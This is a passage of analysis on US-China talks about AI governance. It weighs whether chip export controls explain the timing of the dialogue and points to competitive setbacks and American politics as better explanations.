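The two governments have made some progress on keeping humans in control of weapons, warning each other about incidents and comparing tests. They have made no public progress on slowing development, resolving their dispute over distillation or defining Trump's guardrails, and they still disagree about chip controls. According to a commentary from Fudan University, both sides still value communication, although their rivalry over chips, frontier models and computing power has not eased.

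Chip policy does not reliably predict when the two governments talk. Washington eased its controls on Nvidia's H20 in the summer of 2025 and on the H200 that winter, but the official AI dialogue did not resume until September 2026. Washington tightened the controls again in November, and three days later in Shenzhen, Xi still asked for cooperation on AI safety. If Beijing were making talks conditional on chips, it would more likely have resumed them sooner and protested the new rule by not raising AI in Shenzhen. The earlier easing may still have helped restart the dialogue eventually, by improving relations before the May summit. Beijing has also had only a few weeks to respond to the November rule, and it could do so quietly by sending junior officials to the next round or leaving the channel unstaffed.

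A better explanation is how much each measure would set a country back. Talks have progressed mostly on topics where a country could accept a precaution without falling behind, whereas a settlement on distillation, for example, would deprive Chinese developers of a cheap way to catch up.

American politics explains much of the rest. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kratsios welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". A government with these views would probably avoid binding limits on AI even if it let Nvidia sell China any chip it makes.

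Chip controls could still have affected the military understanding. *Qiushi* blamed export controls for holding up cooperation on military AI, and Beijing's silence about Bessent's claim came days after a new control. But Beijing published the nuclear commitment in November 2024, after two years of broad chip controls. Chinese officials are evidently able to make a public commitment about AI and weapons while Washington restricts their chips, so the silence in 2026 probably has some other cause as well, perhaps that the leaders never agreed on the wording.
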